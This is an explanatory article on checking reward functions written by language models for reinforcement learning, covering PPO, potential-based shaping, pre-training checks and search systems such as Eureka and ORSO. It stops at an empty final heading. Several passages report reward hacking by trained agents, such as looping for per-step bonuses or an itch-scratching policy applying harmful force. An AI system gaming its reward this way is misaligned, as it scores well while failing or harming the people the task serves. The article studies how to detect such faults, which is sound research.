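# Validating reward functions proposed by language models for reinforcement learning

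## Reward functions and how language models write them

Reinforcement learning trains a learner by trial and error. The learner, which may control a simulated robot or a figure in a grid world, acts in an environment and receives a number after each action. Training changes the learner's behaviour to increase the total of these numbers. The reward function is the rule that produces them. It is usually a short program, and for a long time engineers wrote it by hand. Language models can now write such programs from a plain description of the task. Finding out whether a learner trained with one of these programs will do the task takes much longer than writing the program, and researchers have developed several kinds of check to find out.

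### The learning loop

In DoorKey, a task from the MiniGrid collection of grid worlds for research, the learner must find a key, unlock a door and walk to a goal square. The state is the situation at one moment, such as where the learner stands, which way it faces and whether the door is open. The learner has seven actions, including turning, moving forward, picking up and dropping. The policy is the rule the learner uses to choose actions, and it gives each action a probability in each state. An episode is one attempt at the task, from the starting position to the goal or the time limit.

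The return of an episode is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a common setting, a reward of 1 that arrives after 100 steps adds about 0.37 to the return. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the return averaged over the possible random outcomes of an episode.

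Most experiments on generated rewards train policies with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) presented in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. PPO is an actor-critic method, in which the actor is the policy and the critic predicts the future return from a given state. In each round, the current policy acts for a fixed number of steps. The algorithm then compares what followed each action with the critic's prediction. The difference, called the advantage, is positive if the result was better than predicted. The update makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. It also moves the critic's predictions towards the observed returns.

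PPO keeps training stable by removing the incentive to change the policy too much in one update. At the usual setting, raising an action's probability from 0.10 improves the objective only until the probability reaches 0.12. Schulman and colleagues tested this method, called clipping, on seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. The average score was 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 without any limit. Large updates are still possible with clipping, and the textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) warns against treating it as a safety guarantee.

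The reward function affects the policy only through the advantages. If no episode in a batch earns any reward, the critic soon predicts zero everywhere, and the advantages carry no information about the task.

The result of a training run depends partly on chance, through the initial network weights, the actions that the policy samples and often the layout of the environment. A random seed is the number that fixes these draws, and two runs with different seeds can produce very different results. In *RHYVE*, Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm on a manipulation task called FrankaCabinet with one hand-designed reward and eight seeds. The peak success score ranged from 0.000 to 0.689, and three of the eight runs stayed below 0.01. A single run, whether it succeeds or fails, is therefore weak evidence of a reward's quality.

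### Sparse rewards, dense rewards and shaping

The simplest reward for DoorKey is sparse because the agent receives it only once, at the goal. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) contrasts this kind of reward (1 in the goal state, 0 elsewhere) with a dense reward that measures, at every step, how similar the current state is to the goal.

A sparse reward states the task exactly, but the learner has to succeed by chance before it can learn anything. This is a bigger problem when the search is larger. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, trained PPO on DoorKey with the goal reward alone, for 3,000 episodes and with ten seeds. The learner ended with 99.8% success on a 5×5 grid but 2.3% on an 8×8 grid with the same rules. Adding hand-written bonuses for intermediate steps raised success on the larger grid to 100%.

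Adding intermediate rewards like these is called reward shaping, and it can also lower the success rate. On LavaGap, a task where an agent must cross a grid without stepping into lava, the same study found 64.4% success without shaping and 38.2% with shaping that a language model wrote in one attempt. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a comparison of reward-writing systems by researchers at Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh, describes the underlying trade-off. Some rewards are easy to optimise but poorly aligned with what the designer wants, while others are well aligned but too sparse to learn from.

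### What a language model receives and returns

The language model needs a description of the task and a list of the variables its reward function may read. Wang and colleagues tested two prompts. The list in the fuller one explained every action code (for example, 0 turns left, 2 moves forward and 3 picks up) and the three numbers that describe each visible cell, which give its object, colour and state (open, closed or locked). It also covered named fields for the learner's position, what it is carrying, a short text about the latest event and the number of steps so far. The prompt added some design advice, such as to prefer one-time rewards for milestones to repeated rewards. Other systems instead supply the environment's source code, with any existing reward function removed.

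The language model writes a Python function. The environment calls it after every action and passes the returned number to the learner. The program below is a condensed version of the first function that Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote for the 8×8 DoorKey task in one of Wang and colleagues' runs. It keeps the original bonus sizes.

```python
def reward_fn(obs, action, reward, terminated, truncated, info, state):
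    shaped = reward                          # the task's own reward
    if info["carrying_type"] == "key" and not state.get("key"):
        shaped += 0.20                       # first time the key is held
        state["key"] = True
    if "opened door" in info["event_text"].lower() and not state.get("door"):
        shaped += 0.25                       # first time the door opens
        state["door"] = True
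    if state.get("key") and not state.get("door"):
        shaped += 0.01                       # every step between the two
    return shaped, state
```

`state` is a small memory that lasts until the episode ends, so the agent gets the key and door bonuses only once each. The third rule, which looks like mild encouragement to keep the key, gives as much reward for 25 steps of wandering with it as for opening the door, and opening the door ends that reward. A short training run on the original program reached 29% success. The code has no programming errors, and a reader who checked each rule separately might well approve all three.

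### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

There is a form of shaping that cannot create this problem. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proposed giving every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and rewarding the learner for changes in potential. If a step leads from s to s′, the new reward is

r′ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose two states A and B have Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = 1, and γ is 0.9. The step from A to B adds 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9, and the step back adds 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1. The return discounts the second step by a factor of 0.9, so the loop adds 0.9 + 0.9 × (−1) = 0.

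If a plain bonus of 1 for each arrival at B replaces the potential, the learner receives 1 on the first lap, 0.81 on the second, about 0.66 on the third, and so on. Shuttling forever adds up to about 5.26. If the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, the best policy under this reward function never goes to the goal.

Lecture slides by Klassen (2016), *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describe a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm trained a learner to ride a simulated bicycle, rewarding it for driving towards the goal but not punishing it for driving away. The learner rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

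The result for the loop holds for any route. Over T steps the intermediate potentials cancel, and the discounted shaping terms add up to γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the route begins and where and when it ends. If every final state has a potential of zero, the total is −Φ(s₀) for every completed episode, whatever the learner did in between. The proof in Klassen's slides shows that shaping lowers the long-run value of every action in a state by the same amount, Φ(s), so the best action stays the best. Near-optimal policies also remain near-optimal. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that without further assumptions about the environment, any change other than potential-based shaping or rescaling the original reward may make a worse policy optimal.

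The guarantee covers which policy is best, not how fast a learner finds it. Wiewiora (2011) showed in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for a family of algorithms that store a value estimate for each action, potential-based shaping has the same effect as adding Φ to the initial estimates. A good potential therefore serves as a good first guess, while a bad one gives training errors to correct. If the initial estimates are too low, the search for the goal can take time exponential in the number of states and actions.

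Language models seldom write reward programs in this form. Wang and colleagues state that their generated rewards carry no such guarantee, and even a one-time milestone bonus can change which route is best. In the DoorKey example, suppose Φ is 0.2 while the learner carries the key and 0 otherwise, with γ = 0.99. Picking up the key then adds 0.198, dropping it subtracts 0.2, and each step of holding it subtracts 0.002, whereas the generated program added 0.01 for each such step. Human engineers mostly do without the guarantee too. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a study of running on a simulated humanoid, notes that most successful robotics work has used simpler, direct shaping. Anyone who uses a reward without the guarantee has to find out by other means whether it changes the task.

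### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means scoring highly on the reward without doing what its designer wanted. In another of Wang and colleagues' DoorKey runs, the generated program gave a reward of 0.02 for every step forward. The learner walked in circles and accumulated a high reward, but completed the task in about 5% of episodes.

To recognise this, one needs a measure of success that is separate from the reward, called the task metric; for DoorKey it is the share of episodes that reach the goal. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* traces the separation to work by Singh and colleagues in 2009 and writes the designer's problem as a search for the reward R that maximises

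E[F(A(R))]

where A(R) is the policy that training on R produces, F is its score on the task metric, and E denotes the average over chance. Because the training procedure A sits inside the formula, a reward has no quality of its own apart from a learner. The same program can be a good reward for one algorithm, budget or starting policy and useless for another.

The task metric may itself leave out part of what the designer wants. In the same study, one policy for scratching a patient's itch scored well on the benchmark's own measure but at one point pressed on the arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

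### A generated reward as a hypothesis

Because a generated reward's usefulness may change with the learner's competence, Wu and colleagues call it a "reward hypothesis", a candidate training signal that needs testing before anyone relies on it. Researchers may check a candidate to answer any of four questions.

1. Does the code run?
2. Does it prefer the intended behaviour to the alternatives?
3. Can this learner learn from it now?
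4. Does it hold up when the learner improves?

Reward code written by a language model does not always run. Of 108 programs that Wu and colleagues generated for BallBalance, a simulated balancing task, 79% were executable. Code that runs can still produce a policy that fails at the task. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports a run of Eureka, a system that trains a policy on each of several generated rewards and keeps the best. The language model wrote eight rewards for pressing a button with a robot arm, and all eight passed the code check. After a million steps of training on each, the best policy succeeded in 89% of attempts and the worst in none.

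A reward function can prefer the right behaviour but be hard for a particular learner to learn from, or be easy to learn from but prefer the wrong behaviour. The goal-only reward for DoorKey ranks every success above every failure, yet PPO learned almost nothing from it on the 8×8 grid. The bonus for stepping forward was easy to learn from but taught the wrong behaviour. Success rates in the two cases were similar, at 2.3% and about 5%, so the task metric alone does not show that the first reward needs more guidance and the second needs its bonus removed.

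A reward that helps the current learner can also stop helping as training continues. Wu and colleagues argue that a dense reward for coarse progress may help a weak policy improve but later lead a better one away from the task, while a reward that suits the final stage may be too sparse or too badly scaled for a beginner. Their fork tests briefly train copies of one saved learner on different rewards to measure what helps that learner at that point in training. Some faults don't appear until the learner is good enough to exploit them. For example, the reward for holding the key in the DoorKey program has no effect on a learner that has never picked up the key.

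## Checks that need no training

Testing a candidate reward function by training a policy on it is slow. In *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained policies for simulated robot arms on a single graphics card, and one run took between half an hour and about four hours. Other checks need only the function's code, some made-up inputs or a few recorded episodes. They are quick enough for a practitioner to discard many faulty candidates before training starts.

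### Does the code run?

Wang and colleagues first run each generated program in a sandbox that allows only basic operations, such as `abs`, `min`, `max` and `len`, and a mathematics library. There they call the function on made-up inputs of the right type and shape. If the program has a syntax error or crashes, they send the error message to the language model, which gets up to three more attempts.

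Calling the function can reveal errors that a syntax check misses. Wu and colleagues generated 321 reward programs for three simulated tasks, FrankaCabinet, BallBalance and CartPole. All 321 had valid syntax, but 36 did not run.

| Task | Programs generated | Parsed | Executable rate | Failed to run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrankaCabinet | 105 | 105 | 0.905 | 10 |
| BallBalance | 108 | 108 | 0.787 | 23 |
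| CartPole | 108 | 108 | 0.972 | 3 |

The failure rate also depends on how much the language model has to write. In 2024, Sun and colleagues compared their own system, CARD, with three others. Text2Reward, Eureka and CARD used GPT-4 to write whole reward functions. Text2Reward made a single request, and 48% of its programs failed to run, typically because they used undefined variables or departed from the required template. The rate was 17% for Eureka and 12% for CARD. It was 6% for Language to Rewards, where the model only chooses coefficients for reward terms that people have already written.

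CARD discards a program that fails and requests a new one, up to ten times. Sun and colleagues chose this over sending back the error message because a model that repairs an error may also change the logic of the reward. Wang and colleagues do allow repairs, and any repaired program should go through the later checks again.

A program that runs may still misread the environment. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, some programs generated from a short prompt gave MiniGrid's action codes the wrong meaning or read undocumented fields. An automatic scan of the source text can find undocumented names and nonexistent action codes. When the prompt listed every action code and field, the scan found neither problem in any initial or final program, for three language models and two tasks.

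The check was still necessary with the complete description. DeepSeek V4 Pro produced 29 faulty attempts while generating its accepted programs. Of these, 14 contained no function the system could extract, 11 imported forbidden modules, three returned the wrong kind of value and one used an undefined name. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 5 had no rejected attempts.

Passing the scan did not guarantee a useful reward. After full training on programs that had passed at the first attempt, average success ranged from 52.1% for Haiku on KeyCorridor, another MiniGrid task with a locked door, to 99.5% for DeepSeek on the 8×8 DoorKey task.

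A scan for names cannot show whether a condition will ever be true. The DoorKey program shown earlier gives its door bonus when the event text contains "opened door". If the text were "door is now open" instead, the program would run without error but never give the bonus. Replaying a recorded success and printing each reward term would reveal this fault in seconds.

Adding fields to the interface does not always help. When Wang and colleagues removed the event text from both the prompt and the environment, average success on KeyCorridor over five seeds rose from 55.2% to 86.8%. They suggest that the event text had led the model to write overly specific conditions. The size of the gain is uncertain because the runs with and without event text used separately generated programs and results varied widely between seeds.

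### Do successes score higher than failures?

A reward for unlocking a door should give higher scores to episodes in which the door unlocks. A practitioner who has recordings of successes and failures can test this by running the reward program on the recorded states and actions. CARD includes such a test, called trajectory preference evaluation, where a trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one episode.

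Sun and colleagues define the score of a trajectory τ with |τ| steps as its average discounted reward per step:

score(τ) = (r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …) / |τ|

A reward function is order-preserving if every success scores higher than every failure. CARD applies a more lenient version. It calculates how often successes score higher than failures and accepts the reward if this share is above 0.8. Otherwise, CARD skips training and sends the language model the share and details of two trajectories.

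The recordings are 100 trajectories from each of CARD's earlier training rounds. The first candidate goes straight into training because there are no recordings yet to test it on. If the first policy never succeeds, there are no successes to use for comparison when testing later candidates, unless someone supplies them, for example through human demonstrations.

In one case, a robot arm had to unlock a door. The model's first revision of the reward used only feedback from training and had no effect. After receiving feedback from the preference test, the model added a large reward for completing the task, and the success rate rose considerably. Removing the preference feedback also lowered performance in a comparison on three tasks. The comparison shows that the feedback helps the model revise its programs, but does not measure how often the 0.8 threshold rejects a reward that would have trained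 well.

CARD averages reward over the steps of an episode because many tasks end as soon as the learner succeeds, so failed episodes last longer and can collect more reward. But training maximises the total, so the extra reward may be a real fault in the reward function. For example, suppose a reward function gives 0.1 for every step near the goal and 1 for reaching it, which ends the episode. With γ = 0.99 and no time limit, staying near the goal forever earns a discounted total of 0.1 / (1 − 0.99) = 10, compared with 1 for reaching it immediately.

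| Episode | Discounted total | Average per step |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal after 20 steps near it | 2.65 | 0.13 |
| Hovers near the goal for 500 steps | 9.93 | 0.02 |

This reward passes the test, but a learner that maximises the total will hover. Even a constant reward of 1 per step would satisfy the formula, with the two averages at 0.91 and 0.20. Comparing the totals as well is safer.

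### Does the reward agree with a person's ranking?

Labels of success and failure do not record which of two failures is worse. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, proposed a measure that can use such judgements, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person ranks a set of trajectories, or only some of the pairs in it, and the reward function ranks the same pairs by their discounted return. The coefficient is

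σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

where P is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order and Q the number they put in opposite orders. X counts the pairs that are tied only under the reward, and Y those that are tied only in the person's ranking. The result is 1 for full agreement and −1 for a complete reversal.

Muslimani and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car. A safe drive has a return of 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. A fourth option is a risky policy that drives safely nine times out of ten and crashes otherwise, which has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−50) = 4. The two rankings are:

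| Rank | Reward function | Person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safe drive | Safe drive |
| 2 | Risky policy | Staying parked |
| 3 | Staying parked | Risky policy |
| 4 | Crash | Crash |

Four options make six pairs. The rankings agree on five and disagree on one, with no ties, so σ = (5 − 1)/6 ≈ 0.67. Setting the return for a crash below −90 would fix the disagreement. The risky policy's expected return would then be negative, so parking would rank above it and σ would rise to 1.

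Ties lower the score of a sparse reward. Suppose a person ranks one success and three failures of different severity, and the reward is 1 for success and 0 otherwise. The reward agrees with the person on three pairs and ties the other three, so σ = 3/√(6 × 3) ≈ 0.71. Because the coefficient uses the whole return, it would also count the hovering episode above as a disagreement, which does not show up in CARD's average.

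This check takes up the person's time. In Hungry-Thirsty, a 4×4 grid world where the learner cannot eat while it is thirsty, Muslimani and colleagues found that scores based on 12 trajectories correlated highly with scores based on 1,200. A task with more varied behaviour may need a larger set.

In the same study, 11 practitioners chose between pairs of finished reward functions for this task. They picked the one that trained better policies 65% of the time without the coefficient and 93% of the time with it. The "expert" ranking came from the task metric itself, so the coefficient was more closely tied to the measure of success than it would have been with a real expert's ranking.

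Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, tested the coefficient on a harder task, in which eleven practitioners tuned the eight weights of a reward for Lunar Lander, a simulation of landing a craft between two flags. One of the researchers acted as the expert and marked the better landing in 148 pairs of video clips, and the participants worked with 15 of these pairs. After each change to the weights, all participants saw the return of both clips in every pair, and six of the eleven also saw the coefficient.

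The researchers then trained policies on each participant's final reward and ran 125 test landings per reward. On average, the policies landed on the pad in 63% of tests when participants had seen the coefficient and 20% when they had not (p = 0.042). Participants who saw the coefficient also reported a 30% lower workload, though they still adjusted the weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 times in the other group.

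This evidence is encouraging but weak because the groups were small. The standard error for the five people without the coefficient was 0.20, the same as their average, which is possible only if one person's reward worked nearly every time and the other four almost never did. One more good reward in that group would have roughly halved the gap. Both groups could see the same returns, so the study measures how much a single summary number helps people who tune weights by hand. It does not establish a score above which a reward is ready for use.

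Muslimani and colleagues also trained reward models to maximise a smoothed version of the coefficient. On Lunar Lander and two other control tasks, these models did at least as well as models trained with the standard method for learning from preferences. A reward model trained this way should be tested on new pairs, because a high coefficient on the training pairs is not independent evidence.

### Do the model's own samples agree?

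Without recordings or a human ranking, a practitioner can still compare the language model's answers with each other. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process*, request several reward functions for the same task and divide each into components, such as a term for distance and a term for grip. The uncertainty of a component is

U = 1 − (number of samples with a matching component) / (number of samples)

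Two components match if their text or their meaning is at least 95% similar. A component that occurs in 16 of 20 samples has an uncertainty of 0.2, while one that occurs in only one sample has an uncertainty of 0.95. The score is based on a model's tendency to give consistent answers on subjects it knows well.

The system then removes reward functions whose components duplicate those of another candidate and searches numerically for good weights for the rest. According to the description, candidates with high uncertainty get a longer search, but the published pseudocode divides the search budget by the uncertainty, which would give them a shorter one. Anyone who reimplements the method has to choose between the two.

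Across 35 simulated tasks, the system needed about 52% as many training runs as Eureka to reach its best rewards. A version without the uncertainty screening reached similar success but needed more runs. This is good evidence that the screening avoids duplicate work, but not that components with high agreement are correct.

Other results in the same study suggest that rejecting rare components would discard some useful ones. The rare components, those with an uncertainty above 0.9, were often ideas that the human-written rewards lacked. When Yang and colleagues removed them from a reward for a simulated robot hand and retrained the policy, it performed worse.

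Components that appear in most samples can still be wrong. Samples from one model with one prompt share the same training and the same gaps in the task description, so their errors are not independent. Wang and colleagues found that generated programs repeatedly included per-step bonuses large enough to outweigh the task's own reward. If a model writes such a bonus in most of its samples, the bonus gets a low uncertainty score.

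The similarity measure can also miss a decisive difference. Consider these two lines:

```python
shaped_reward -= 0.1 * distance_to_goal
shaped_reward += 0.1 * distance_to_goal
```

The two lines differ in one character out of 39, so a measure that counts edits rates them about 97% similar, above the threshold for a match. But the first line encourages the learner to approach the goal, and the second encourages it to move away.

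*Chain of Uncertain Rewards with Large Language Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Mo, 2026) uses a related score, uncertainty, in the opposite way. Uncertainty is 1 minus the higher of two similarities, one based on text and the other on numerical representations of what the code does. The language model rewrites components with high uncertainty, and the system keeps the most consistent version. This would tend to remove the unusual components that helped in Yang and colleagues' experiment.

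Mo nevertheless reports better performance than earlier systems on 29 tasks, at a lower cost. Both systems also tune the weights with Bayesian optimisation, which uses past results to choose the next values to try, so the overall gains do not show which treatment of rare components is better. Agreement is a sound basis for removing duplicates, but a rare component needs closer inspection before removal.

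### Restricting the model to a potential

A different approach limits what the language model may write. The model supplies only the potential Φ(s), either as a function or by scoring states, and fixed code adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the task's own reward. Shaping of this form leaves the best policy unchanged, so nobody needs to check each bonus for loops the learner could exploit, though the program still has to run without errors.

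This guarantee no longer holds if the implementation departs even slightly from the formula, which is an easy mistake to make. Progress is often rewarded by subtracting the current distance to the goal from the previous one. This equals Φ(s′) − Φ(s), with Φ equal to minus the distance, and omits the discount factor. At γ = 0.99, a step that raises the potential by 1 followed by a step back then adds 1 − 0.99 = 0.01 to the discounted return. Repeating the loop forever adds about 0.50, or about 5 if the potentials are ten times as large, which could outweigh a goal reward of 1. Wang and colleagues give the missing discount as one reason their generated rewards carry no guarantee.

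Potential-based shaping can also reward the wrong behavior at the end of an episode. Suppose Φ is 5 beside the goal and 0 at the goal, the goal reward is 1, the discount factor is 0.99, and training treats a time limit of 100 steps as the end of the episode. Leaving out the constant −Φ(s₀), a learner receives 0.99¹⁰⁰ × 5 ≈ 1.83 for waiting beside the goal until time runs out, but only about 0.83 for reaching the goal after 20 steps. Setting the potential to zero in every final state, including those at the time limit, removes this incentive.

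The potential may change during training only if the amount the code subtracts at each step equals the undiscounted potential it used at the end of the previous step. If the code recalculates the old potential after an update, the terms no longer cancel.

Shaping can also affect the ranking tests. Suppose the task's own reward is 1 at the goal, and Φ is 10 at the start and 0 in every final state. Shaping then lowers the discounted total of every completed episode by 10. That is a reduction of 0.5 per step for a 20-step success but only 0.02 per step for a 500-step failure, so CARD's test now ranks the failure above the success. The best policy has not changed, so the test would be rejecting a harmless reward.

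The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient can avoid this problem. Muslimani and colleagues proved in 2025 that, for tasks without a time limit, potential-based shaping leaves the coefficient unchanged if the trajectories in each pair share the same distribution of starting states. Otherwise, shaping can reverse the order of their returns. For example, if one trajectory has a return of 5 and starts at a potential of 3, while another has a return of 4 and starts at a potential of 0, shaping changes their returns to 2 and 4.

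The restriction protects whichever policy is best under the task's original reward, so any faults in that reward remain. If the language model writes the entire reward, as in Wang and colleagues' tests on simulated running and hopping, there is no original reward to protect. A poor potential can also slow learning. Wu and colleagues took their potential from a critic trained earlier in the same run, and they warn that an immature critic adds stale or noisy estimates.

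### What these checks leave open

A ranking test covers only the behaviour in its sample. A learner trained with the DoorKey reward for stepping forward learned to walk in circles. A sample of direct successes and learners stuck against a wall would have missed this problem, because it contains no learner collecting the bonus in a loop. Muslimani and colleagues recommend a more varied sample, drawn from policies partly trained on different rewards. A new reward can still lead to behaviour that no earlier policy has shown, and a short probe run is often the quickest way to find it. CARD adds the trajectories from each training run to its collection, so the test covers more behaviour for later candidates. The guarantee for potential-based shaping covers all behaviour, but it applies only to the shaping terms.

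None of these checks measures whether an agent can learn from the reward. PPO learned almost nothing from the goal-only reward for DoorKey on the 8×8 grid, yet that reward would pass CARD's test. It also agrees fully with a person who only distinguishes success from failure, and it is a trivial case of potential-based shaping, with Φ zero everywhere.

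## Comparing candidates by training on them

A learner may still learn nothing from a candidate that passes the checks that take little compute, and the usual way to find out is to train on it. The practitioner trains one policy on each candidate, scores all the policies on the same task metric and keeps the candidate whose policy scored best. The language model then receives the results and writes revised candidates. The comparison has to use the task metric because each candidate has its own scale, so a return of 50 under one reward may come from worse behaviour than a return of 5 under another.

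Training reveals differences between candidates that earlier checks miss. In the work for *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, a test of whether each new reward scored an expert demonstration above random behaviour rejected none of roughly 600 candidates. Yet rewards from the same batch can produce very different policies, as in the button-pressing run described earlier.

### Eureka's loop

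*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) presented the system that most later work builds on. The system gives GPT-4 a task description and the parts of the simulator's source code that define the state and the actions, then runs a search as follows.

1. GPT-4 writes 16 reward programs.
2. PPO trains a policy on each program that runs, and the task metric scores the policy.
3. Eureka selects the highest-scoring program in the batch and saves it if it beats the best from earlier rounds.
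4. Eureka writes a summary of the winner's training, which lists the value of each reward component and of the task metric at several checkpoints.
5. GPT-4 receives the winning program and the summary, and writes 16 new programs.

The search stops after five rounds, and Eureka repeats it five times for each task. That makes up to 16 × 5 × 5 = 400 training runs per task.

Large batches protect the search against faulty code. Even if each program had an independent 80% chance of failing, all 16 in a batch would fail only about 3% of the time. In every environment that Ma and colleagues tried, the first batch contained at least one program that ran.

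The summary in step 4, called reward reflection, helps the model find the part of the program that needs changing. When the success rate is 20%, for example, a grip bonus that stayed at zero throughout training hints at the cause, which the success rate alone does not. When GPT-4 received only the task metric, the average score on nine robot tasks fell by 28.6%.

Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 simulated tasks with ten kinds of robot. Its rewards outperformed those of human experts on 83% of the tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. For the nine tasks without a simple success rate, they used the score

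(generated − sparse) / |human − sparse|

where each term is the task metric of a policy trained on that kind of reward, and the sparse reward is the task metric itself. A score of 1 therefore means that the generated reward did as well as the expert's.

These results are strong evidence that the search finds rewards that do well on the chosen metric. The experts' rewards had an advantage, because the PPO settings had been tuned for them. Each final reward was also tested in five new training runs, so the published scores do not depend on one lucky run. However, the search itself picks the best-scoring candidate after only one run of each, which favours candidates that had a good seed.

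Revising rewards over several rounds worked better than writing more of them at the start, with two rounds of 16 programs outperforming one batch of 32. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* found a more mixed pattern when it divided 16 Eureka candidates into rounds in different ways. The division made little difference on seven of ten robot-arm tasks, but a single batch of 16 did worst on the other three (opening a drawer, inserting a peg, and picking up and placing an object). Feedback seems to help most on tasks that the first batch does not solve.

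### What later systems changed

Later systems change parts of this loop. CARD screens candidates before training. RF-Agent arranges past rewards in a search tree so it can return to an earlier design when a line of revisions fails. REvolve keeps several separate populations of rewards and produces new ones by altering or combining their members. RDA, introduced in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026), replaces the task metric with a model that analyzes videos of the policy.

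In October 2026, *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compared six published systems under matched conditions. Claude Opus 5 wrote all the rewards, and every system except CARD trained 40 policies per search. REvolve did best on three of the four task groups and came second to RDA on the fourth, humanoid tasks. The study found no other consistent differences larger than the uncertainty. CARD used about a tenth of the training steps and scored lower, but the drop in scores was smaller than the reduction in training would suggest.

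The study also tested 30 individual design choices, of which only four clearly helped:

- showing the language model the last four turns of the conversation
- summarising the feedback
- ranking candidates by task success
- evaluating the checkpoint with the highest return under the candidate's own reward.

The researchers then modified RDA one choice at a time, using four tasks for development. The resulting system, ERA-U, ranks candidates by a model's judgement of the videos. A variant, ERA-S, differs only in ranking them by the benchmark's own measure. ERA-S came first and ERA-U second across all 21 tasks, and also when the development tasks were excluded. Simple changes did at least as well as more elaborate search methods, though the researchers tested this only in robotic control and with one model writing the rewards.

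Checking a generated reward by comparing it with a hand-written one can be misleading, because a reward unlike the expert's may still work well. The researchers measured the distance between each round's best reward and the benchmark's own reward, ignoring differences due only to potential-based shaping. Over five rounds, the distance fell significantly in one of 40 combinations of system and task, and rose in ten. The distance also had almost no correlation with the policies' scores.

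Eureka bases each new batch of rewards on the winner of the latest round, even if an earlier round produced a better one. *R2E* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps the five best rewards from all rounds. It also gives the language model three roles: looking for new ideas, making cautious adjustments, and combining good rewards. The share of new ideas falls as the search goes on.

When every system used Qwen3-Max as its language model, R2E had the best result on all six tasks in one benchmark. Its average normalised score was 2.49, compared with 1.46 for Eureka. Much of this gap comes from FrankaCabinet, where R2E scored 1.000 and the human-designed reward scored only 0.123, so R2E's result counts as 8.1 times human performance. The second column below, calculated from the published results, leaves that task out.

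| System | Average over six tasks | Average without FrankaCabinet |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka | 1.46 | 1.13 |
| RF-Agent | 2.15 | 1.26 |
| R2E | 2.49 | 1.36 |

R2E still leads, but by much less. In this study, RF-Agent also scored higher than an automated version of REvolve, although REvolve was the strongest published system in the October comparison. The ranking of systems evidently depends on the tasks and the language model.

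### Dividing a training budget

Eureka gives every candidate a full training run, even one that is clearly failing halfway through. Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *ORSO*, treat the choice of reward as a model-selection problem, in which several learners compete for a limited amount of training. Each candidate has its own policy, and ORSO repeats four steps:

1. Choose a candidate.
2. Train its policy for one slice, equal to a hundredth of a normal training run.
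3. Score the policy on the task metric.
4. Update the records that guide the next choice.

When the budget runs out, ORSO returns the policy with the highest score and the reward that trained it. With a budget of ten full runs, Eureka's method could test only ten of 16 candidates, while ORSO can divide the same budget into 1,000 slices and try all 16.

The rule for choosing a candidate has to avoid two mistakes. If it commits too early, it may miss a better reward, and if it keeps exploring, it wastes training on poor ones. The most successful rule in the experiments was D³RB, which Dann and colleagues developed for general model selection. It is based on regret, the total shortfall of a candidate's policy compared with the best possible policy. After n slices the regret is

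Regret(n) = (J* − J₁) + (J* − J₂) + … + (J* − Jₙ)

where J* is the best possible score on the task metric and Jₖ is the policy's score after slice k. The candidate's regret coefficient d is, apart from a small minimum value, the regret divided by √n.

Because J* is unknown, D³RB starts with a low guess of d for every candidate. It always trains the candidate with the smallest d√n, and it doubles a candidate's guess when that candidate's scores are too far behind another's to be consistent with the guess. This keeps d√n roughly equal across candidates, so the number of slices a candidate receives is roughly proportional to 1/d². If one candidate's d is four times another's, it gets about one sixteenth as much training.

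Zhang and colleagues proved that, with high probability, the regret of every candidate stays below

6d\*√(n\* + 1) + 5c√((n\* + 1) ln(K ln T / δ))

Here n\* is the number of slices given to the best candidate, d\* is its regret coefficient, K is the number of candidates, T is the total number of slices, c is a constant and δ is the allowed probability of failure. The bound limits how much training ORSO can waste on a poor candidate, relative to the training the best candidate needs.

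The proof assumes that one candidate has the highest cumulative score from the first slice to the last, and that its average score keeps rising. The guarantee therefore does not cover a reward that starts behind and overtakes the others later. Early selection is most likely to go wrong in this case, which Zhang and colleagues use to explain the danger of choosing too early.

Zhang and colleagues tested ORSO on six simulated control tasks, with budgets of 5, 10 and 15 full training runs and sets of 4, 8 and 16 candidates. At the largest budget, its task score was 56% higher than that from training each candidate in full. ORSO on one graphics card reached the level of the human-designed rewards about as fast as full training did on up to eight cards, according to estimates based on the time per PPO update.

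Even simple selection rules, such as training the current leader most of the time and occasionally a random candidate, did much better than full training. Much of the saving therefore comes from stopping poor runs early, whichever rule is used. The choice of rule mattered more with 48 or 96 candidates on a task where a four-legged robot learns to run. There D³RB reliably found a good reward, while the greedier rules on average did not beat the human-designed one.

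### Starting from an earlier policy

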